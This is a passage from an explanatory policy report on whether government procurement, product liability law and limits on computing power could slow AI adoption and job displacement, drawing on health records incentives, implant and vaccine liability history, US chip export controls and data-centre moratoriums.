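The average price fell by 95% in six years, and by 1968 private customers were buying most of the output. Government orders gave manufacturers the volume to improve their production, and the lower prices then attracted other buyers. The figures don't show how fast prices would have fallen without those orders, but the government was the only customer in 1962, so its refusal to buy would almost certainly have delayed the technology. AI companies already have many private customers, so withholding government orders now would have much less effect.

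Electronic health records provide better evidence because researchers could compare hospitals that were eligible for government payments with hospitals that weren't. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals bonus payments through Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, if they used electronic records, with penalties later for those that didn't. Acemoglu and colleagues note that adoption rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha showed in 2017 that annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones. The difference between these increases suggests that the payments added about eight points a year.

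David Dranove and colleagues had found a smaller effect in 2015, using a looser definition of adoption and only the first years of the programme. Among independent hospitals, 77% had electronic records by 2011, compared with an estimated 67% without the payments. These hospitals would have reached 77% by 2013 anyway, only two years later. Because much of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted regardless, each additional adoption cost the government about $48 million.

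The same kind of payment rule could also slow adoption. If Medicare refused to pay for a diagnosis that no clinician had reviewed, for example, private hospitals would have a strong reason to keep clinicians involved. Such a rule would reach much further than one about government offices, because public insurance pays for 43% of the country's health spending. It would give less protection to a hospital's billing clerks, because Medicare doesn't pay for their work separately.

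### Buying AI that extends workers' skills

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to use this influence to change what kind of AI employers adopt. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their hypothetical example from aircraft maintenance, one AI tool guides an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. Another helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults and practise on realistic cases. An airline could install either tool equally fast, but the two would affect mechanics very differently.

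Changing the direction of a technology differs from changing its speed. Suppose hospitals' adoption of AI rises by ten percentage points a year, and each point displaces 200 clerks. Hospitals would lose 2,000 clerks a year, or 20,000 over the ten years to full adoption. Halving the speed of adoption would cut the losses to 1,000 a year, but they would last twice as long, so the total would still be 20,000. If hospitals instead chose tools that displaced half as many clerks, they would also lose 1,000 a year, but adoption would continue at full speed and the total would fall to 10,000.

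The proposal concentrates on health care and education, where the public pays much of the bill. Governments would set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, then buy tools that meet them. Medicare and Medicaid could also adjust what they pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. Governments could run competitions with prizes instead of writing detailed specifications, to avoid committing to one supplier. Powell and Jung (2026) make a similar case for Europe in *Acceleration is not a strategy*. They want public buyers to steer AI companies towards specific social problems, and they found that 85% of AI applications target general process improvements.

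Pro-worker AI is hard to specify in a contract because, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, it is a different way of using AI. One hospital might use a model to coach nurses, while another uses the same model to replace them. A buyer would have to write rules about staffing and use, then check that the hospital followed them. Some tools also help one group of workers at another's expense. If AI lets nurse practitioners treat patients who used to need a doctor, their skills become more valuable, but doctors' skills may become less valuable.

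The benefit may not last, either. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaboration than automation, because a tool that works alone must be almost flawless, while an adviser can sometimes be wrong. As AI makes fewer mistakes, this difference will protect fewer jobs. They also warn that firms train AI on their employees' expert work. Unless the contract forbids it, an AI assistant could collect the examples used to train a system that replaces the people it assists. They concede that their evidence that the market neglects pro-worker AI is largely anecdotal. Their proposal is worth testing in a few hospitals and schools, but relying on it to prevent rapid displacement would be risky.

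### What a buyer cannot stop

A government can refuse to use AI, but that doesn't stop an insurer from replacing its clerks with AI if it doesn't need the government as a customer. Even within government, a refusal may only change the supplier. In 2026 all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the Pentagon reportedly demanded the right to use its model for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). Agencies kept adopting AI from other companies, and the personnel office planned to expand its use of AI after a government-wide agreement with OpenAI.

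Conditions on contractors could reach further into the private sector. A president might require firms to limit AI layoffs among employees working on federal contracts, as past presidents have set minimum wages for such workers. But federal courts blocked much of President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors, and a rule about automation would probably face a similar challenge. Firms could also avoid the rule by moving the affected staff to other work or no longer bidding for federal contracts.

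Slow purchasing might also leave officials with too little experience to regulate AI well. An agency that has used AI to process claims, for example, will have seen some of the ways it fails. When the White House (2025) announced the April memos, the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed outdated purchasing for a widening gap in federal AI adoption. Acemoglu and colleagues say that governments badly need AI experts, but industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

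Everyday use of a chatbot teaches officials little about how to evaluate one, and a government can hire specialists without replacing its clerks. Britain employs AI engineers inside government to build and test new uses. The US Office of Management and Budget requires agencies that run their own evaluations to use data they define themselves, which the supplier should not be able to see. A cautious state could run the same tests and still delay deployment. New York kept an inventory of its agencies' AI systems but repealed the impact assessments, which would have taught officials more about how those systems work.

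## Does legal liability slow deployment?

A court can order any firm to pay for harm it causes, even an insurer that never sells to the government and so isn't bound by purchasing rules. A firm that expects to pay for injuries may wait until a technology is safer, limit its use or decide against it. Liability has driven suppliers out of some markets. But liability is unlikely to slow most job losses from AI, because the law generally doesn't treat losing a job to a machine as an injury.

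### How a possible lawsuit affects the decision

Liability affects deployment through what a firm expects to pay later, whereas a permit is something the firm needs before it starts. If a hospital thinks an AI system has a 2% chance each year of leading to a claim that costs $5 million, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. The system has to save more than that to be worth using.

With a new technology, nobody knows whether the chance of a $5 million loss is 0.2%, 2% or 10%, so the expected cost could be anything from $10,000 to $500,000. Firms usually insure against such risks, but an insurer that can't estimate a risk will charge more for it or exclude it from the policy. A software supplier may also use its contract to shift risk to its customer, by capping what it will pay or requiring the customer to cover any claims against it (an indemnity). Somebody still bears the cost, and if that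 party goes bankrupt, injured people look for another defendant with money.

Whether liability slows deployment also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a firm pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Suppose an AI system would save a hospital $1.2 million a year but injure five patients, at a cost of $600,000 each. Having staff check its output would cost $200,000 and reduce the injuries to two. Reasonable care requires the check, because it prevents $1.8 million of harm.

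| Hospital's yearly gain or loss | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | −$0.6 million | +$1.0 million |
| Strict liability | −$1.8 million | −$0.2 million |

Under negligence, the hospital installs the system and pays for the check. Under strict liability, it also has to pay for the two injuries that the check doesn't prevent, so it delays installation. If better software halved the number of injuries every year, the delay would be about three months.

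Strict liability can also delay a system that is safer than the people it replaces. If a hospital's careful staff injure three patients a year, the hospital pays nothing for those injuries under negligence. If it had to pay for every injury caused by software doing the same work, it might keep the staff even if the software would injure fewer patients. In practice, strict product liability usually falls on the manufacturer and requires a defect, but manufacturers pass at least part of the cost on to customers.

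### When suppliers of medical implants withdrew

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break apart and patients sued. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the business. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost the company over $40 million.

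DuPont stopped supplying materials for any permanent implants, and other large companies did the same. About 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof of insurance.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. The comparison excludes jaw and breast implants, which had attracted most of the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. Implant patenting then fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left the market.

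Patenting by American firms fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers selling in the United States, which suggests that the loss of supplies was the main cause. Both groups would have been affected by any loss of patient confidence in implants or fear of being sued, but the foreign makers could get materials more easily from suppliers outside the country. Some firms may also have moved their research to other devices, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this explains at most 17% of the effect.

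Patenting of medical implants fell after lawsuits against the companies that supplied their materials. Patents measure invention rather than use, but regulatory data show a similar relative decline in new implants reaching the market. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability in 1998, and patenting recovered four to five years later. It didn't overshoot to make up for the lost years, so the lawsuits seem to have prevented some inventions rather than just delaying them.

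A simple model in the paper explains why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose the most that customers would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between zero and $1. With no liability and no production cost, the supplier charges 50 cents and sells to half of them. If each unit brings an expected liability cost of 40 cents, it charges 70 cents and sells to 30%. If that cost exceeds $1, no customer would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier stops selling. A company whose main business is in other markets loses almost nothing by leaving.

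The AI industry has a similar structure, with a few large developers supplying models to many smaller firms. Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, and Gans cites their result as a warning that the prospect of regulation could delay AI. If developers had to pay for every injury caused by a customer's product, they might forbid medical uses. This would slow deployment sharply, but it would stop careful medical firms along with careless ones.

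Lawsuits against the maker of a product seem to have narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. A firm facing major litigation over a type of device was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new product of that type while the litigation lasted, which was about seven years on average. Rivals making the same type of device also slowed down, but less. Other product lines were unaffected, applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and patenting did not fall.

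Firms might have been sued over devices that were already in decline. To check this, Galasso and Luo used two regulatory changes that affected how likely lawsuits were, including a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected makers of the most strictly reviewed devices, and found similar results. Devices introduced during and after litigation were also safer. Liability can also encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo cite earlier work showing that device patenting fell in states that made doctors less liable for malpractice, possibly because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment.

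### Light aircraft and childhood vaccines

Congress has twice reduced liability to revive an industry. American manufacturers shipped 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office. Until 1994, people could sue a manufacturer over a plane of any age, and many planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. *Public Law 103-298* (1994) ended most liability for small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old.

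Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. Cessna had stopped making small planes because of lawsuits and started again soon after the law passed. The experts GAO consulted rated the law the most important cause of the recovery, but they also credited a strong economy and new schemes for sharing business aircraft. They blamed the earlier slump partly on recessions, the cost of owning a plane and declining interest in flying. These other causes must have mattered a great deal, since shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Aircraft prices rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, although manufacturers faced far fewer lawsuits.

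Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study safety. When a plane reaches the limit, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but its design stays the same. The researchers found that accidents became less likely once planes passed the limit. Owners flew them less, particularly at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Less liability therefore didn't make old planes more dangerous, though the study can't show whether manufacturers took less care with new ones.

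Lawsuits against three makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984. By 1986 only two companies still made it, and the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine each had a single maker. That year Congress set up a federal compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose. Injured people now generally claim from the programme and can sue manufacturers only in limited circumstances.

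*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compared four vaccines covered by the programme with others that were not. Annual production of each covered vaccine rose by about 4 million doses relative to the others, but the increase was clear only from the third year. The paper found no clear effect on prices or clinical trials. Production and trials responded three to six times as strongly when Medicare began paying for certain vaccines, so a reliable customer helped supply much more than reduced liability did.

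The evidence from vaccine prices is mixed. In 1990 the manufacturer Lederle said it had cut the price of its combination whooping cough vaccine from $11.40 to $5.41 a dose because lawsuits had fallen, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Including the new vaccine tax, the price fell only 13%. Over the same period, Merck raised the price of its measles, mumps and rubella vaccine from $15.15 to $24.11.

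Liability may not have been the main reason vaccine makers left the market. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, argue that high fixed costs and strong competition leave room for only one or a few makers of each vaccine. More companies began leaving in the mid-1960s, when courts were moving towards strict liability, but safety regulation was tightening and government purchasing was growing at the same time. The paper could not separate the effects of these three changes. There were 26 licensed manufacturers in 1967 and 12 in 2002, long after Congress had limited their liability.

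The implant study is the strongest evidence that liability can slow a technology, but it describes an extreme case in which suppliers risked millions of dollars for almost no revenue. AI developers would have more reason to stay in a market that earned them a lot of money.

### Liability for AI in Europe and America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that if a defect causes physical or psychological injury or destroys personal data, such a company must pay compensation even if it was not at fault. A contract cannot remove the victim's right to that compensation.

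People still have to show that the product was defective, though courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the new rules put more pressure on the maker of a medical chatbot than on the maker of software that processes invoices. In October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

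A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to win claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development, where a company can cause harm before selling anything.

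American law is less settled. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Colorado's 2024 law requires developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, which is close to a negligence standard, but the state postponed it until at least June 2026. California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Of two bills introduced in Congress that year, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under product liability law, while the RISE Act would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems.

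Courts have started to apply existing liability law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old user to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s later that year and agreed to settle in January 2026. This is a plausible example of liability restricting a dangerous use, though regulators and parents were also pressuring the company. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds.

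### What insurers exclude

Insurers could in principle slow AI more broadly than courts do, because many customers and lenders won't deal with an uninsured firm. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from the insurance data company Verisk. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an exclusion for other business policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

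When an insurance policy excludes AI errors, the firm carries the risk itself. A large bank can do that, but a small medical practice may decide not to use the system. A start-up with few assets may go ahead because it can declare bankruptcy if something goes badly wrong. Exclusions could therefore discourage cautious firms more than reckless ones. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI errors, so firms that can afford the premium can still insure against them.

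The exclusions have had no obvious effect on adoption so far. The share of American firms using AI kept rising through 2026, although it might have risen faster without the exclusions. Many ordinary uses, such as drafting emails, carry little risk of a large claim.

### Why losing a job is usually not an injury

Liability makes a firm pay damages for breaking a legal duty or selling a defective product. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks with reliable software has normally done neither, so the clerks have no claim against it, even if their loss is large and predictable. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't specifically forbid, and a firm doesn't owe damages to the workers of rivals it takes business from.

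Better AI widens this gap. In the hospital example, the cost of injuries falls as the software improves, so liability discourages its use less. But software that makes fewer mistakes can also replace more people. Strict liability may delay AI in driving or medicine, where errors hurt people, and this would benefit drivers and nurses. It would help office workers much less, because their employers mostly risk financial errors, which firms can usually manage through contracts.

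Curl and Rozenshtein list economic harm from automation separately from AI's other harms. Their example of a law addressing it is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives performers a right against AI imitations of their voices. Most workers have no comparable right to their tasks. A legislature could create one by making employers compensate everyone they replace. This would work much like a tax on displacement, except that the money would go to the worker.

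In some countries, dismissal law can already make employers liable for dismissing workers whom they replace with AI. Chinese employers can dismiss an individual worker if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had replaced its manual collection of map data with AI and dismissed an employee who did the work. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not a major change in objective circumstances. A Hangzhou court reached a similar conclusion about a worker who had refused a transfer that would have cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan.

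These rulings make it more expensive to replace workers with AI but don't prohibit it. A Chinese employer normally owes a dismissed worker one month's pay for each year of service, and twice that if the dismissal is unlawful. If AI costs 30% of the wage, a firm that unlawfully dismisses someone with five years' service recovers the ten months' pay it owes in about 14 months, instead of seven for a lawful dismissal. A worker can ask to be reinstated instead, which is a stronger obstacle. But Chinese law also permits mass layoffs after major technological changes, as long as the employer first tries to change people's contracts and consults staff. A large company might therefore find it easier to replace a whole department than one person.

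European countries generally accept new technology as a reason for dismissal but attach conditions. French law lists technological change as a valid ground, but the employer must first try to retrain the worker or find them another post. German courts rarely question a decision to automate, but they check whether the job has really disappeared and whether the employer chose fairly among comparable staff. In 2019, a Spanish court in Las Palmas ruled that replacing an office worker with a software robot did not justify her dismissal. In 2025, a court in Rome upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose employer was cutting costs and using AI for part of the work.

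Dismissal law can't protect people a firm never hires. An employer can avoid the law's costs by leaving jobs empty when people retire or resign, and one that expects dismissals to be expensive has a reason to hire fewer people. This is a serious weakness because the clearest signs of harm from AI are among early-career workers.

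## Can control of computing power set the pace?

Employers can't use AI unless somebody has the chips to run it, and a few companies control most of the supply. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips for AI, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC's most advanced factories rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which is harder to do with software because anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

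A government that wanted to slow AI could limit compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. It did so for national security, not to protect jobs, but the policy is the best available test of what a limit on compute can do.

### Training a model and running it

AI companies use compute for research experiments, for the long final training run that produces a model, and for running that model for customers. The blogger felipecalerof writes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the final training run uses only about a tenth of all research compute, but this figure is based mostly on an estimate for one company in one year.

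A limit on research or training affects what future models can do, but doesn't stop firms from using existing ones. Employers are far from using those fully, since only about a quarter of American firms used AI at all in autumn 2026. Even if all training stopped, firms could keep replacing workers with existing models for years. A training limit would slow displacement mainly by delaying systems that could take over more tasks.

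A limit on running models reduces their use straight away by raising the price. In the ten-firm example from the discussion of automation taxes, AI costs 30% of the wage and firms automate 66.5% of their tasks. If a chip shortage doubled the price to 60% of the wage, they would automate 36.5%, close to the 35% that would be best for them jointly. A tax could have the same effect, but the government would collect the money that goes to chip owners in a shortage.

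Like a token tax, both kinds of limit affect AI use in general and can't be aimed only at the uses that displace workers. The same chip can process an insurance claim or make a joke video, and the video may need far more computing. When chips are scarce, they go to the buyers who can pay the most, and an insurer can pay a lot if using them saves a clerk's salary.

A regulator who watched only training runs would also miss gains that come from running a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that governments wrote their rules on the assumption that better models come from larger training runs, while developers were starting to get better results by letting a model reason for longer each time somebody uses it.

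### What chip controls did to Chinese AI

The United States first restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies found several other ways to get computing power. Some bought smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. Others used weaker chips that were legal at the time. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

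US policy was also inconsistent. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, which gave Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries a way to buy chips. A year later it issued guidance saying that sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence and, according to Quartz (2026), had needed one since 2023. Nobody knows how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the meantime, and the guidance let data centres keep using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. In January 2026 the government had also begun to review individual applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

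The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on some benchmarks. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that American critics accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia hardware and of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

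The controls may still have held China back, because without them the gap might have closed. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have no newer American models to distil. Even so, four years of restrictions have at best kept Chinese developers a few months further behind than they would have been.

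The effect on use is easier to see. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after two days of heavy demand for Kimi K3 brought it close to the limit of its chips. Many users also found the model slower than its American rivals. Moonshot had enough compute to build a leading model but not enough to serve everyone who wanted it. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so that others could run it on their own chips. But K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill the memory of about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips even if each weight took up only half a byte.

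### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. In early November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips from European cloud companies, a practice American law did not yet forbid (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Later that month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

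According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers of advanced chips have needed a US licence since 19 November if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

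"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure officials use to compare different chips. An H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run at which California's AI safety law starts to apply.

The limit covers a single data centre or several that work together as one. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but a company can answer customers' requests from separate sites. The limit therefore looks more likely to hinder Chinese companies in training models than in serving customers.

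Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The rule is too new to show whether they are right. Such a delay would slow development, but it would slow adoption much less, because Chinese employers could keep installing existing models.

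### Shortages nobody planned

Memory chips and electricity have both run short as companies build AI data centres, which gives some idea of what a deliberate limit would do at home. The market researcher IDC, whose forecasts appear in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

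AI companies can outbid phone makers because they expect to earn more from each memory chip. Buyers of cheap phones have therefore borne much of the cost of the shortage, while AI use has kept growing. A government that restricted the supply of chips without deciding who could buy them should expect a similar result.

Electricity grids limit AI more directly. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can now supply, and not all of them will go ahead, according to the International Energy Agency's November forecast (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The agency still expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030.

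Some AI companies have responded to scarce computing power by rationing use instead of raising prices. Anthropic, for example, introduced weekly limits for its heaviest subscribers in August 2025. Neither the scarcity nor the rationing has visibly slowed adoption across the economy. The share of American firms using AI kept rising through 2026, while memory and grid connections were scarce. It might have risen faster without these shortages, but an ordinary office needs little computing power to start using AI, so scarcity is more likely to restrict the heaviest users.

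### Moratoriums on data centres

A moratorium on new data centres would deliberately create a shortage of computing power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national one in March 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The next month, Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium on large data centres until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a closed paper mill. Local governments have passed moratoriums more easily. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025. These local measures mostly reflect worries about electricity, water and noise, not jobs.

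Singapore and Ireland have longer experience of restricting data centres. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and began accepting a limited number again in 2022. Many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for several years. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced this with a policy that lets them connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

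These bans moved construction elsewhere, which is leakage. They could do little to slow adoption, since a bank in Singapore can use a model that runs in Malaysia or Texas. An American moratorium would matter more, because the United States has a large share of the world's data centres. But it would affect only new buildings, and operators could still put faster chips into existing ones.

felipecalerof's objection is that a moratorium would restrict the use of AI as much as its development. It would hold back simple tools that give institutions time to practise, and specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Someone worried about job loss might welcome a limit on use, but would still want one that treated AlphaFold differently from software that replaces clerks.

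### Why a fixed cap weakens

Any fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive as developers learn to do more with the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could train a model to the same level a year later with a sixth of the compute, and a government would have to cut physical compute by about 83% every year to offset the gain.

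| Years after the cap | Operations needed to match a 10²⁶ run at the start | What a 10²⁶ run is worth in operations at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

No government could plausibly remove five-sixths of the industry's chips every year. If a government kept its cap on computing power fixed, developers could still gain as much in three years as they would from 216 times more computing power.

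Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

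Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they would cancel out that tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

A cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because some new methods help only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient. Developers under a fixed cap would never reach the size at which they got the larger gain. Davidson thinks this effect changes the measured rate of progress only slightly. Even if it reduced the yearly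 gain from sixfold to threefold, a government would have to cut compute by 67% a year to offset the rest.

Weaker caps are also harder to enforce. Several proposals for international agreements rely on inspectors watching every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. After Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that inspectors have to watch many more clusters if leading models need less compute than outsiders thought. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and that the most capable may have used more compute. The most dangerous abilities might therefore still require large clusters.

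The sixfold figure is for training, and efficiency gains in running models are less regular. The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index. Part of the drop came from cheaper chips and price competition, but much of it came from smaller models that could do the same work. A cap on the computing power used to run models would therefore weaken quickly for tasks that AI can already do. In the ten-firm example, a shortage kept automation at 36.5% of tasks. If running efficiency also improved sixfold a year, the same chips could handle every task in the industry within seven months.

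A cap on the compute used to run AI might restrain harder tasks for longer, because models that reason at length or work for hours as agents can use much more compute per job than a chatbot uses per answer. Cheaper AI also encourages people to use more of it. When Moonshot released its relatively cheap Kimi K3, analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising (Liu, 2026, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*).

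### Limits that change over time

Some recent proposals try to avoid the weakness of a fixed cap by limiting the compute that companies use for research, which produces most new algorithms. A proposal by felipecalerof would combine a yearly cap on each company's research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches that cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs. Officials could tighten or loosen all three as evidence came in, and a company that showed it could manage faster progress safely would get a higher cap.

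The case for this depends on how much research compute matters when AI can do more of the researchers' work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the company also had to buy more compute to test the extra ideas, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. Under the formula, cutting research compute by 90% would slow progress to about 35% of its former rate. But if AI then made research labour ten times as productive, progress would be 26% faster than before the cut, so here too the cap would have to keep tightening to hold progress down.

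The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for certain uses instead of a cap. The government might require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Another option is to let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

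These proposals aim mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a limit that does so could speed up displacement. If a company had to reserve 70% of its compute for customers, it might cut prices to use it all, and employers would then automate more. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's larger scheme, could also speed up displacement. Countries would trade a limited number of permits for compute under an agreement between the United States and China, which have so far only held talks about AI. AI would still spread widely outside the riskiest fields, and the plan's forecast for economic growth in 2032 is 50%, according to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*.

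Seb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that Plan A gives a central authority too much power over who gets compute and what they may research, and leaves too little room for experiment. Adjustable caps have a milder version of this problem, because someone must decide each year how fast an industry may advance. Automatic rules would reduce this discretion, but officials would still have to choose what triggers them. They could use how well a model predicts text after its initial training, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested for voluntary limits. Unlike a compute cap, this measure accounts for better algorithms. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

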